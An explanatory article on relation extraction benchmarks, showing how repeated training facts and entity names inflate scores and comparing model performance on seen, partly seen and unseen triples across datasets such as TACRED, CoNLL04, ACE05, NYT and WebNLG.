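# Lexical-overlap shortcuts in relation extraction: predicting relations from entity names instead of context

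## Relation extraction, its benchmarks and the shortcut through names

Relation extraction is the task of finding which relation, from a fixed list, a text states between two entities, such as people, companies, cities or dates. The result is a triple, written (head, relation, tail), such as (Microsoft, founded_by, Bill Gates). Engineers extract triples automatically to fill knowledge graphs, the databases of linked facts that search engines and question-answering programs use, because filling them by hand is slow.

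A relation extraction system can predict a triple from what the sentence states, or from the two entity names if they appeared together in training. Test sets often repeat training facts, so a system that relies on names can score highly. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the system would extract a fact that was not in its training data.

### The task and its four forms

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues illustrate the task in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* with a sentence from Mike Penner's obituary. The sentence lists two survivors, his brother John, a copy editor at the Times, and his former wife Lisa Dillman, a Times sportswriter. A system should extract six triples from it. Two link Penner to his survivors: (Mike Penner, spouse, Lisa Dillman), since former spouses count, and (Mike Penner, siblings, John Penner). The other four give John Penner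 and Lisa Dillman each a job title and an employer, the Los Angeles Times.

"John Penner" and "sportswriter" are a person and a job title, the kinds of things that the title relation connects, but in this text the sportswriter is Dillman. The right answer is therefore no_relation, the label used when the text states none of the listed relations between two entities. The two entities are called the argument pair (head and tail, or subject and object), and the other words of the text are the context. The obituary looks easy to a person, but the best system in a 2015 evaluation missed the marriage.

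Researchers pose relation extraction in several forms, which differ in what the system is given and what it must output. In pair classification, the system receives a sentence with both arguments marked and chooses one label, either a relation from a predefined list or no_relation. In end-to-end extraction, it receives unmarked text and must find the entities, usually give each a type, and then relate them, so if it misses an entity, it also misses that entity's relations. Triple extraction also starts from raw text, but the output is only a list of triples, usually without entity types.

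Document-level extraction covers all the entities in a longer text, where the evidence for a relation may be several sentences apart. *DocRED* (2019), which introduced the main benchmark of this kind, uses the example of a text about Riddarhuset, a building in Stockholm. The fourth sentence says the building is in Stockholm and the first says Stockholm is the capital of Sweden, so together they support the relation (Riddarhuset, country, Sweden). A reader who already knows that Stockholm is in Sweden needs only the fourth sentence, and a reader who knows where the building is doesn't need the text at all.

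### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test set has ten argument pairs, each a person and a city. The sentences express lives_in for three pairs and born_in for one, and the other six are labeled no_relation. A system predicts lives_in for the three lives_in pairs, the born_in pair and one no_relation pair, and predicts no_relation for the other five.

Precision is the share of the system's extracted relations that are right, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the relations in the test set that the system found, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

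F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

This is micro F1, which pools all predictions. Macro F1 computes a score for each relation and averages them. The score is 0.75 for lives_in and 0 for born_in, so the average is 0.375. Ignoring a rare relation lowers a system's macro F1 much more than its micro F1.

The five correct no_relation answers added nothing to the score because the average leaves that label out. If every pair gets one label and all labels count, each mistake is both a false positive for the label chosen and a false negative for the label missed. Precision, recall and micro F1 then all equal accuracy, and a system that always answers no_relation gets 60% on the toy test. On TACRED, the most widely used benchmark, it would get 78.6%, since *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) counts 12,184 no_relation examples among the 15,509 in the test set. Leaving no_relation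 out of the average brings that score to zero, but predicting a relation for a no_relation pair still lowers precision.

End-to-end scoring also needs a rule for when an argument counts as found. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020), in *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, distinguish three. Strict scoring requires the correct word span and entity type for both arguments, boundaries scoring requires only the correct spans, and relaxed scoring accepts an entity if the system assigns the correct type to at least one of its words. Several papers had compared their own boundaries results with other papers' strict results, which overstates performance on the ACE05 benchmark by about 5%.

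The Ign F1 metric, from *DocRED*, excludes facts that appear in both the training and test sets, because a model may have memorised them. *KnowRA* (2025), a method for document-level extraction, still reports it alongside ordinary F1. Ign F1 is only a partial filter, because it keeps a test fact if its two names occurred in training under a different relation.

### The benchmarks

TACRED holds 106,264 examples from news and web text, covering 41 relations of people and organisations. Of these examples, 79.5% are labelled no_relation. Stanford NLP, which released the dataset, kept so many negatives to stop models from producing false positives on real text. The training sentences come from the 2009–2012 rounds of a yearly evaluation, and the test sentences from the 2014 round. *DocRED* counts 5,976 different facts in the 21,773 TACRED examples that state a relation, so each fact appears between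 three and four times on average.

Many of the original crowd-sourced labels were wrong. Alt and colleagues ran 49 models on the development and test sets, and trained linguists then rechecked the examples whose labels at least half of the models failed to predict. The linguists changed about half of those labels, and the models' average F1 on the test set rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The corrected version is called TACREV. Wrong labels that most models reproduced were rechecked only if they fell into a small control sample.

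Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, relabelled all of TACRED, including the training data, and judged 23.9% of the labels incorrect. They also merged some relations, such as being a member of another organisation and being a subsidiary of one. In several cases they reviewed, only an internet search could settle which of the two applied. On such examples the old benchmark tested knowledge about the names, because the sentence did not contain the answer. In *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, Zhou and Chen (2021) show that scores depend heavily on the version of the dataset, with their best classifier getting an F1 of 74.6 on TACRED, 83.2 on TACREV and 91.1 on Re-TACRED.

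The other benchmarks need less introduction.

- SemEval-2010 Task 8 is a pair classification set of 10,717 sentences with nine relations, such as Cause-Effect, plus Other. Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*, admitted only common nouns as arguments, so there are no personal names to memorise. Words still recur: many Content-Container examples involve a box or a suitcase. The official score is macro F1 without Other.
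- CoNLL04 is an end-to-end set of 1,441 news sentences, each with at least one relation, and the relations are Kill, Live in, Located in, Work for and Organization based in. As Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, point out, each relation goes with its own combination of argument types. If two people stand in any relation at all, it is Kill.
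- ACE05, also end-to-end, has six broad relations, such as Part-whole. Its arguments are often pronouns or common nouns, so "it" and "people" occur in training and test sentences without denoting the same thing.
- SciERC consists of 500 scientific abstracts with seven relations, such as Used-for, between methods, tasks, materials and the like.
- NYT pairs New York Times text with facts from a knowledge graph. Han, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, count 694,491 examples and 53 relations in the original version, NYT-10. Triple extraction work uses a smaller, filtered version.
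- WebNLG began as a dataset for generating text. Crowd workers wrote sentences to express given triples from a knowledge graph, and triple extraction runs the exercise backwards.
- DocRED has 5,053 human-annotated introductions of Wikipedia articles and 96 relations. Its annotators overlooked many true triples. *Revisiting DocRED* (2022) supplies a corrected version, Re-DocRED, on which baseline models score more than 12 F1 points higher. *Relation as a Prior* (2025), which tests large language models on both versions, gives 12.5 triples per training document before the correction and 28.1 after.

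### Telling a model which words are the arguments

Most systems in this literature build on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, or on a close relative. BERT turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector that depends on all the other tokens in the input. Because a plain sentence doesn't mark which two names the model should relate, systems usually insert marker tokens around them, a method that *Matching the Blanks* (2019) found best on all four of its tasks. In "Bill was born in Seattle", one pair of markers encloses the subject, "Bill", and a second pair encloses "Seattle". The model joins the vectors that BERT computes at the two opening markers end to end and feeds the result to a small classifier, which outputs a probability for each label.

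Zhou and Chen compared ways of representing entity names on TACRED with the large version of BERT. Plain markers around the names gave an F1 of 69.7. Replacing each name with a placeholder for its type, such as person or city, gave 70.6, and markers that showed both name and type gave 72.9. Names therefore helped even when the types were given, and Zhou and Chen recommend keeping them. We can't tell from this gain what about the names helped, because the vector at an opening marker mixes the name with the rest of the sentence and the classifier cannot separate them.

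### The shortcut in a toy training set

Take nine training sentences about three people and three cities.

| Argument pair | Wording in its three sentences | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, Turin | "born in", "a native of", "Turin-born" | born_in |
| Paul Reyes, Lima | "lives in", "has settled in", "shares a flat in" | lives_in |
| Ines Koch, Graz | "flew to", "gave a talk in", "wrote about" | no_relation |

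The classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. At the start all three labels have the same score, so p is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. Suppose the model learns only to raise the score of the correct label for each pair of names by an amount s. The loss becomes log(1 + 2e^−s), which is 0.013 at s = 5, so training is nearly finished even though the model has not used the words between the names.

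Further training then changes the weights very little. In this kind of classifier, the correction to every weight scales with the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. For the correct label, that gap falls from 0.67 at the start to 0.013 at s = 5, which is about fifty times smaller. The corrections shrink for all the weights, including those that might have connected "a native of" with born_in.

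The model correctly labels a test sentence about Anna Berg's birth in Turin, which adds to its score. It also assigns born_in to a sentence reporting that Berg has lived in Turin since 2015, which is wrong. When a sentence is about a person who never occurred in training, the model guesses.

The toy example is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the wording predicts the labels as well as the names do and the loss favors neither. A model could have learned the wording and ignored the names. In a real training set, a phrase like "born in" recurs across hundreds of entity pairs, which makes it useful to learn. But only a pair whose label changes from sentence to sentence forces the model to use the context. A model will probably use both names and wording, relying most on names where the same pairs repeat and the wording varies.

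NYT closely resembles the toy example. Its makers looked up each pair of names in the knowledge graph and gave every sentence that mentions both names the relation they found there, a method called distant supervision. Han and colleagues give the example "Bill Gates retired from Microsoft", which this procedure would label as founder. A model that ignores the sentence and memorizes the relation for the pair reproduces the labelling rule exactly.

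Human-labelled data show signs of the same problem. Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, found that a BERT model read a sentence giving Washington state as a woman's birthplace and predicted that she lived there. In the training set, "Washington" occurs only with the residence relation. The same model predicted no_relation for a sentence about Bank of America's takeover of Countrywide Financial, and "Bank of America Corp." occurs in training only with no_relation. Both errors are hand-picked, and Peng and colleagues say only that the skew may have caused them, but the errors illustrate entity bias, a learned link between particular names and a relation that the model applies without support from the context. The extreme case is retention, where a model outputs a whole triple because it memorised that triple in training, regardless of what the test sentence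 states. The concern dates back at least to TACRED, where Zhang and colleagues replaced names with type placeholders partly to keep their model from overfitting to specific entities.

### What a name can supply

A name carries at least three kinds of information, and a rule against any use of names would exclude some that careful human readers also use.

Relying on entity identities remembered from the labelled data is the hardest to defend. The remembered fact is unnecessary if the test sentence states it and misleading if the sentence states something else. It also does not help anyone building a knowledge graph, because they already have the facts in the training set.

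A type cue is what a name reveals about the kind of thing it refers to, as distinct from its identity. A reader who has never heard of JFK International Airport can tell from the name that it is an airport, which rules out relations such as spouse. Using type cues to rule out relations is legitimate and sometimes necessary. One TACRED sentence reports a transfer to Camp Hope, Iraq. If "Iraq" were hidden, a reader could not tell whether the place is a country or a state, which have separate labels. It is an error, however, to choose a relation from type cues alone. In another TACRED example, the pair is a person called Baldwin and the words "chief executive". The types fit the title relation, but the chief executive is someone else, so the label is no_relation.

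The TACRED labels may be biased towards entity types. Crowd workers could choose only among relations that matched the two given types, and Stoica and colleagues estimate that about 5% of examples had a wrong type. When Zhou and Chen added type information to the markers, F1 rose by 3.1 to 3.9 points on TACRED but by only 0.2 to 0.8 on Re-TACRED. They suspect that TACRED's wrong labels favour models that use entity information. If so, part of the gain on TACRED came from matching annotation errors.

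It is contested whether using world knowledge from pretraining counts as a shortcut. BERT and its successors process enormous amounts of text before they see any labelled example, and may hold facts about well-known entities. Some of this knowledge, such as that Sweden is a country, is part of ordinary reading competence. DocRED draws the line sensibly by having annotators keep a relation only if the document reflects it, without reliance on outside knowledge. By that rule, founder is the wrong answer for the sentence about Gates's retirement, even though it is true. Someone who only wants a database of true facts may not mind. But a system that answers from pretraining adds nothing to what the language model already held, and it will go wrong on a text that reports a change, such as a new chief executive.

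The spelling of a name can also be evidence of a relation. When a text calls a boy Ruben and then Ruben van Assouw, the overlap between the two strings is a good part of the reason to label them alternate names. Peng and colleagues found that a model given entity types instead of names missed this example.

### Other meanings of lexical overlap

The phrase "lexical overlap" is better known from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that leading models tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared their words. For example, such a model predicts that "the judge thanked the senator" entails "the senator thanked the judge". This overlap is within a single test input, so a model can make the error even on words that never appeared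 in its labelled data. In relation extraction, the overlap is between the test set and the training set. A test set with entirely new names would remove this overlap but would not fix the inference problem.

Two neighbouring tasks offer closer precedents. In coreference resolution, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing, *Lexical Features in Coreference Resolution* (Moosavi and Strube, 2017) drew attention to pairs of expressions that corefer in both the training and the test data. In named-entity recognition, which finds and types names, *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva, 2017) scored systems separately on names seen and not seen in training, and found that performance was higher where the training and test names overlapped more.

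The 2021 paper by Taillé and colleagues extends this split from single names to triples. A test triple is seen if the whole triple appears in the training set, partly seen if a training triple shares its relation and one argument in the same position, and unseen otherwise. By this definition, 23% of the test triples in both CoNLL04 and ACE05 are seen.

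## Scores on facts seen and not seen in training

Taillé and colleagues scored four end-to-end systems on CoNLL04, ACE05 and SciERC, with separate scores for seen, partly seen and unseen triples (which they call exact match, partial match and new). The systems date from 2020 and 2021 and build on BERT, which is much smaller than current language models.

The sorting compares names as strings, separately for each relation. For example, the CoNLL04 training set contains (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln), so a test sentence that states this triple with the same names counts as seen. If the test sentence uses "Abe Lincoln" instead, the triple is partly seen, because Booth is already the head of a Kill triple. A Live in triple about President Lincoln is unseen if no Live in triple in the training set has the same person or the same place. An unseen triple can therefore consist of two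 names that appear many times in the training set.

### Four systems and a lookup table

All four systems start from the base version of BERT, except on SciERC, where they start from SciBERT, a version pretrained on scientific papers. Differences between their scores therefore come from what each system adds to the pretrained model.

SpERT scores spans of words as possible entities, then pairs the entities it finds. For each pair, its relation classifier receives a vector for each argument and a third that summarises the words between them by keeping the largest value any of those words has in each of 768 positions. Taillé and colleagues also trained a version without the third vector, called Ent-SpERT, which reduces the classifier's input from 2,354 numbers to 1,586.

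TABTO, named after its paper's title, "Two are better than one", keeps BERT's weights fixed and trains two more encoders. One processes the sentence as a sequence, and the other processes it as a table with a cell for every pair of words. TABTO has no SciERC score because it cannot output an entity nested inside another, which SciERC requires. PURE trains two separate copies of BERT. The first finds the entities, and the second predicts the relation from the sentence with markers around those entities.

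The baseline, which Taillé and colleagues call a retention heuristic, works as a lookup table and uses only the names in the test sentence. If a name occurred in the training set, the heuristic gives it the type it most often had there. If two names form a training triple, it outputs the relation they most often had.

The table gives strict F1, averaged over five training runs.

| | Seen | Partly seen | Unseen | All |
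|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04: share of test triples | 23% | 34% | 43% | |
| Retention heuristic | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| Ent-SpERT | 92.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 64.7 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.1 | 64.7 | 73.8 |
| PURE | 89.9 | 66.6 | 58.5 | 68.2 |
| ACE05: share of test triples | 23% | 63% | 14% | |
| Retention heuristic | 34.3 | – | – | 20.8 |
| Ent-SpERT | 75.1 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
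| SpERT | 82.6 | 55.6 | 38.4 | 60.6 |
| TABTO | 81.6 | 58.1 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 57.9 | 44.0 | 62.6 |
| SciERC: share of test triples | under 1% | 30% | 69% | |
| Retention heuristic | – | – | – | 0.7 |
| Ent-SpERT | – | 38.1 | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| SpERT | – | 43.0 | 33.2 | 36.2 |
| PURE | – | 42.2 | 32.6 | 35.6 |

SciERC has only five seen triples, too few for a score. On the other datasets, every model scores highest on seen triples, lower on partly seen ones and lowest on unseen ones.

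The overall score is close to an average of the group scores weighted by group size. For SpERT on CoNLL04, 0.23 × 91.4 + 0.34 × 66.9 + 0.43 × 58.5 gives 68.9, and the reported score is 69.0. Seen triples contribute about 21 of those 69 points. The scores on the other two groups, 66.9 and 58.5, better indicate how SpERT would do on new facts.

### Why the lookup table works on one benchmark and fails on another

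On the seen triples of CoNLL04, the heuristic scores 90.9, which is higher than PURE and within two points of the best model. Its precision of 84.1% and recall of 22.5% on the full test set of 422 triples imply that it output about 113 triples, of which 95 were correct. Only about 96 test triples appeared in training, so the heuristic found nearly all of the seen triples. Its overall score is only 35.5 because it cannot find the other 326.

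ACE05 has the same proportion of seen triples, and there the heuristic scores 34.3 on them and 20.8 overall. One might guess that it fails to find them, but it doesn't. Under boundaries scoring, which ignores entity types, it found about 257 of some 267 seen triples. The trouble is that it output nearly 1,100 triples to get them, so more than 800 were wrong. (Strict scoring takes away about 25 more, because the heuristic got a type wrong.)

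The false alarms come from ACE05's many pronouns and common nouns. A pair of names like Booth and Lincoln nearly always has the same relation, but two words like "it" and "people" are usually unrelated. In the ACE05 training data, "it" is labeled with every entity type but most often has no label.

Taillé and colleagues measure how well training labels predict a test item's label using label consistency, the share of the item's training occurrences that have its test label. For seen triples, it averages 91% on CoNLL04 and 62% on ACE05. *ChEMU 2020*, which evaluated extraction from chemical patents, uses the entropy of a name's training labels, −Σ p log₂ p, for the same purpose. If a name always has the same label, the entropy is 0 and remembering that label is enough. If "water" occurs ten times in training, five times with the label for solvents and five times with none, the entropy is 1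 bit and remembering the word isn't enough to determine its label next time.

On the seen triples in ACE05, SpERT scores 82.6 and the lookup table scores 34.3, so SpERT must be using something besides the identity of the entity pair to decide when the relation holds. We can't infer this from CoNLL04, because a model that uses the sentence and a model that repeats the training set would both score about 90 there.

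### Removing the summary of the context

SpERT and Ent-SpERT give the cleanest comparison in the experiment because they differ only in the summary of the words between the arguments. On CoNLL04, leaving out this summary does not lower the score on seen triples (92.3 without it, 91.4 with it, a difference smaller than the spread between runs), but lowers it by 6.1 points on partly seen triples and 4.3 on unseen ones. This is what one would expect if the model can predict the relations in seen triples from the entity names but needs the context for the rest.

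Taillé and colleagues describe the loss as generally concentrated on partly seen and unseen triples, but their ACE05 results show the reverse. Removing the summary lowers the score by 7.5 points on seen triples, 7.2 on partly seen ones and only 2.1 on unseen ones. This makes sense given the lookup table's results, because when the same two words are related in one sentence and unrelated in the next, a model needs the context most for pairs that appeared in training. On SciERC the losses are 4.9 and 3.8 points for the two groups that have scores.

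The summary helps mainly by preventing wrong extractions. On CoNLL04, Ent-SpERT, which lacks the summary, has higher recall than SpERT (71.2% against 68.7%) but much lower precision (59.2% against 69.4%). It finds about 10 more correct triples than SpERT and outputs about 80 more wrong ones. A model without the summary seems to relate names just because they appear in the same sentence and fit a relation.

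Ent-SpERT still has some access to context, because BERT's vectors for the two arguments carry some information from the words between them. The experiment measures what one explicit summary of those words adds, so the summary's small effect on a group of triples doesn't mean that context is irrelevant to them.

### The same split on newer extractors

The gap persists in newer models. Luo, Chen and Zhan (2026), in *A Multi-granularity Interaction Network for Relational Triple Extraction*, applied the same three definitions to their own system and eight others published since 2020. They tested on rebuilt versions of NYT and WebNLG that contain more unseen triples than the originals. All nine systems score higher on seen than on unseen triples on both datasets. On the rebuilt NYT, CasRel, from 2020, scores 85.8 on seen and 42.3 on unseen triples, a gap of 43.5 points. The 2026 system scores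 89.1 and 52.6, a gap of 36.5 points. It uses the base version of BERT, so these results are little evidence of how a much larger language model would do.

Scores on partly seen triples fall between those on seen and unseen triples, with one exception. On the rebuilt WebNLG, the 2026 system scores lower on partly seen triples (57.2) than on unseen ones (58.7).

Luo and colleagues also found that a system with a higher overall score can do worse on new facts. On the rebuilt WebNLG, OneRel beats TPLinker by 1.8 points overall but trails it by 3.7 on unseen triples. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) had warned of this problem after examining the overlap between training and test data in datasets for several tasks, including relation extraction. When the overlap is large, a model that memorises well can outscore one that generalises better.

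The four systems show no such reversal on CoNLL04, but the seen triples there do little to distinguish them. Their scores on seen triples are within three points of one another, while those on unseen triples range from 54.2 to 64.7.

### How much of the gap comes from finding the names

The gap between SpERT's scores of 91.4 on seen triples and 58.5 on unseen triples may not be due to memory alone, because the two groups differ in other ways. The easiest of these differences to estimate is how hard the entity names are to find.

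An end-to-end system can output a triple only if it finds both names, and it finds names seen in training more easily. On CoNLL04, SpERT's F1 for finding names is 95.4 for names that occurred in training and 81.2 for names that did not. If these scores are treated as the chance of finding a name, and errors on the two names of a triple are independent, the system finds both names 91% of the time (0.954²) when both are familiar and 66% of the time (0.812²) when both are new. Even with a flawless relation step, it would then score only about 66 on triples made of new names.

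SpERT actually scores 58.5 on unseen triples. By this estimate, it picks the right relation for nearly nine in ten of the unseen triples whose names it finds, and finding names accounts for 25 of the 33 points between its seen and unseen scores. TABTO comes even closer to its ceiling. Its score of 83.1 on new names gives a ceiling of 69%, and it scores 64.7 on unseen triples.

The estimate probably overstates how much of the gap comes from finding names, though. F1 is only roughly a probability, and errors on two names in the same sentence probably go together, since a strangely written sentence makes both hard to find. If they always coincided, the system would find both new names 81% of the time, and names would account for about 14 of the 33 points. Some unseen triples also contain a familiar name, which makes them easier to find than the estimate assumes. CoNLL04 can't have very many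 of these. Half of all its test names are new, and a seen triple contains none of them and a partly seen triple at most one, so if the names in triples are typical, the unseen triples must contain about two thirds of the new names.

Other experiments measure finding names and relating them separately. In *SciER*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) annotated 106 full machine-learning papers with datasets, methods, tasks and the relations between them. One test set had ten papers from the same collection as the training papers, and the other had six newer papers, mostly on topics that the training papers don't cover. PURE's F1 for finding names fell from 81.6 on the first set to 72.0 on the second. When PURE was given the correct names, its F1 for relating them fell only from 74.0 to 73.6. PL-Marker, another pipeline system, shows the same pattern.

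Six papers are a small sample, and this split differs from Taillé's because newer papers still mention many old datasets and methods. But the results are good evidence that new names hurt name finding far more than relation prediction. They also show that the squared estimate is crude. If errors on names were independent, the drop in name finding would have lowered PURE's end-to-end score on the newer papers from 52.7 to about 41, but it fell only to 49.5. I therefore think names account for closer to 14 points of the CoNLL04 gap than 25.

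In pair classification the model receives both entity names, so it doesn't have to find them. Zhou and Chen removed every TACRED test example with an entity that occurs in the training set, which left 4,599 of 15,509. Their best classifier scored 78.7 on the filtered set and 74.6 on the full set. Scores didn't fall after filtering on the corrected versions of TACRED either. Zhou and Chen warn that the filtered and full scores are not directly comparable, because the mix of labels differs. If the filtered set has a smaller share of no_relation pairs, for example, a classifier has fewer chances to lose precision. The result therefore rules out a large drop on new names like the one in the end-to-end scores, but it doesn't show that new names are easier.

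Names helped even on this filtered set, where BERT-large scored 77.0 with names and types and 75.8 with types alone. None of these names appeared in the labelled training data, so the gain can't come from remembering labelled facts and must come from information in the names' spelling or from what BERT learned in pretraining.

On ACE05, errors in finding names explain less of the low score on unseen triples. SpERT's F1 on new names is 74.2, so even in the worst case, where both names are new and errors are independent, it would find both 55% of the time. Its score on unseen triples is 38.4. At least 17 points of the loss therefore have some other cause, and probably more, since 82% of the names in the test set are familiar from training.

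### Repeated facts may also be easier facts

The ACE05 scores are also hard to explain by memory alone. SpERT's gap between seen and unseen triples is 44 points on ACE05 and 33 on CoNLL04, although memorised triples are a much poorer guide on ACE05. If memory were the main cause, one would expect the larger gap on CoNLL04. The experiment doesn't rule out that a model combines memory with context, using the remembered pair as a hint and the sentence to confirm it. A simpler possibility is that the pairs that recur are the ones people express in short, standard ways, such as "his wife", which recurs constantly and leaves little doubt about the relation.

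CoNLL04 contains a similar example, a test sentence that is little more than the dateline "MILAN, Italy (AP)". The triple linking the city to its country is likely to recur, because agencies file many reports from the same cities. It is also easy to extract whether or not it appeared in training, because only a comma separates the two names.

Repeated facts can also come with repeated wording. Two test sentences in CoNLL04 use almost the same words to report the Warren Commission's finding that Oswald shot at Kennedy from the sixth floor of a Dallas building. If the training set contains a third report of that finding, a model may benefit from the familiar wording as much as from the familiar names. Partitioning the test set by triples can't separate these two effects, because triples contain only names and relations.

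"Unseen" means absent from the labelled training data. Taillé and colleagues explicitly leave aside overlap with BERT's pretraining text, so an assassination described in a hundred pretraining articles still counts as unseen if the few hundred labelled sentences don't mention it. Such overlap would tend to raise the scores on unseen triples and make the measured gap smaller than the full effect of familiarity.

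The CoNLL04 groups are small, with about 96 seen, 143 partly seen and 181 unseen test triples. The spread that Taillé and colleagues report, 1.4 points for SpERT on the unseen group, measures variation between training runs on the same test set, not the variation that would come from sampling different test sentences. If we treat the scores as success rates, the 8.4-point gap between SpERT's partly seen and unseen scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so on this dataset alone it could be due to chance. The 24.5-point gap between its seen and partly seen scores is too large to be chance, and on ACE05, which has larger groups, both gaps are far too large.

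### What follows from the split

Taillé and colleagues conclude that retention of known facts is a key factor in benchmark performance. The split between seen and unseen facts supports part of this conclusion, because a benchmark score depends heavily on how many test triples repeat the training set. On CoNLL04, a program that reads only the entity names can match trained models on the repeated triples. Those triples therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model can extract relations from text.

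Within a test set, facts seen in training also tend to have names that are easier to find, and probably plainer sentences, so higher scores on them don't show that the models answered from memory. Taillé and colleagues suggest separating these effects with a benchmark of template sentences filled with either seen or unseen pairs, so that the wording stays the same while the familiarity of the pair changes. Another way is to write sentences that contradict a triple seen in training, which they did on a small scale in the same paper by swapping killer and victim.

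## Repeated facts in NYT and WebNLG, and splits rebuilt to remove them

On CoNLL04 and ACE05, 23% of the test triples also occur in the training set. On NYT and WebNLG, the two standard benchmarks for triple extraction, the share is about 90% because of how the two datasets were created.

### Labelling newspaper sentences from a database

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, labeled NYT by distant supervision, matching facts from Freebase, a large collaborative database, to sentences in the New York Times. This method can label a sentence with a relation it doesn't state.

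To see how often this happens, Riedel and colleagues took 100 matched examples for each of three common relations. The sentence did not express the relation in 38% of the examples for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for one place containing another, an average of 31%. On Wikipedia text the rates were between 10% and 20%. Newspapers often mention a person and a country together because of some event, and have no reason to add that the person is a citizen.

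Distant supervision also explains the repetition. Because the label depends only on the two names, a pair that appears in twenty sentences produces the same triple twenty times. The version of NYT used for triple extraction has 56,196 training sentences, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing, so about 85% of its sentences are for training. If the sentences were assigned at random, only a test fact that occurs in no other sentence would be certain to be new. A test fact that occurs in one other sentence would have an 85% chance of also being in the training set. With two other sentences, the chance would be 1 − 0.15², or about 98%.

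In WebNLG, the repetition comes from reusing the same database facts in several combinations. Luo and colleagues cite a test sentence about bionico, a Mexican food, that also names Mexico's leader and its inhabitants. A training sentence covers bionico, Mexico, the same leader and the currency, so two of the three triples in the test sentence are also in the training set.

### How much of the benchmark score comes from repeated facts

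Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022, *Does it Really Generalize Well on Unseen Data?*) sorted the NYT and WebNLG test triples into seen, partly seen and unseen, using Taillé and colleagues' definitions. They retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, all built on BERT-base. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Seen | Partly seen | Unseen | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT: share of test triples | 89.61% | 8.64% | 1.75% | |
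| CasRel | 93.8 | 64.6 | 45.4 | 90.1 |
| TPLinker | 96.0 | 65.9 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
| PRGC | 92.9 | 65.4 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
| WebNLG: share of test triples | 91.10% | 7.47% | 1.43% | |
| CasRel | 92.0 | 54.3 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| TPLinker | 92.6 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 89.0 |
| PRGC | 92.1 | 56.2 | 34.5 | 88.0 |

TPLinker gets about half of the unseen NYT triples right, but there are so few of them that its overall score is still 92.4. If it got none of them right, that score would drop by less than one point.

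The scores for the small groups are unreliable because Lee and colleagues computed each group's score only on sentences whose triples all belong to that group. That leaves 88 sentences for the unseen group in NYT and 17 in WebNLG, where a single sentence can change the score by about six points. The 21-point difference between TPLinker and PRGC on unseen WebNLG triples is therefore weak evidence about which is better.

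The errors in the NYT labels suggest that the systems rely on more than what the sentences state. If 31% of the test labels have no support in their sentences, a system that extracted exactly what each sentence states could find at most 69% of the labelled triples. Even with perfect precision, its F1 would be at most 2 × 0.69 / 1.69, or 82. At the 20% error rate that Riedel and colleagues found for containment, the limit would be 89. TPLinker scores 92.4, with a recall of 92.5%. If the filtered version of NYT kept errors at anything like these rates, TPLinker must be outputting many facts that the sentences don't state. It could do this using stored triples or type cues, since a person and a country in one news sentence often have the nationality label. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on three relations and the filtering may have removed some of the bad labels.

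Label errors also lower the scores on unseen triples. If a labeled triple is absent from the training set and the sentence doesn't state it, a model can't get it from either. Some of TPLinker's failures on unseen NYT triples are therefore probably due to label errors.

### Moving rare facts into the test set

Reshuffling the sentences at random doesn't help. Lee and colleagues tried a million random splits and never got more than 2% unseen triples. They instead built new splits with a rule that works on triples:

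1. Find the triple that occurs in the fewest sentences.
2. Move every sentence that contains it to the test set, so that the triple no longer occurs in training.
3. Repeat with the next rarest triple.

Starting with rare triples keeps the test set varied, because a common triple would fill it with hundreds of sentences about one fact. The new training, validation and test sets are the same size as the old ones.

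Some seen triples remain in the test set because all the triples in a sentence must go to the same set. For example, a sentence might say that a little-known singer was born in Oslo, Norway. It goes to the test set because no other sentence states the singer's birthplace, but it also states that Norway contains Oslo, as many training sentences do. In the rearranged NYT, 14.20% of the test triples are seen, 66.72% are partly seen and 19.08% are unseen. For WebNLG, where sentences with several triples are more common, the shares are 45.47%, 34.20% and 20.33%.

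The rule can't have produced the whole test set, though, because every sentence it moves contains at least one triple absent from training. In the rearranged NYT, 348 of the 5,000 test sentences contain only triples that also appear in training. Lee and colleagues may have added these to fill the set.

All three systems score much lower on the rearranged data. On NYT, TPLinker falls from 92.4 to 64.7, CasRel from 90.1 to 62.9 and PRGC from 89.1 to 62.6. On WebNLG, TPLinker falls from 89.0 to 69.1.

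Most of the fall on NYT comes from the change in the mix of test facts. To see this, keep TPLinker's scores on the three groups as they were in the original split, and weight them by the new proportions:

0.142 × 96.0 + 0.667 × 65.9 + 0.191 × 50.3 = 67.2

The mix alone would lower the score by about 25 points, and the actual drop is 27.7. The same calculation gives 65.1 for CasRel and 65.3 for PRGC, each two to three points above that model's actual score.

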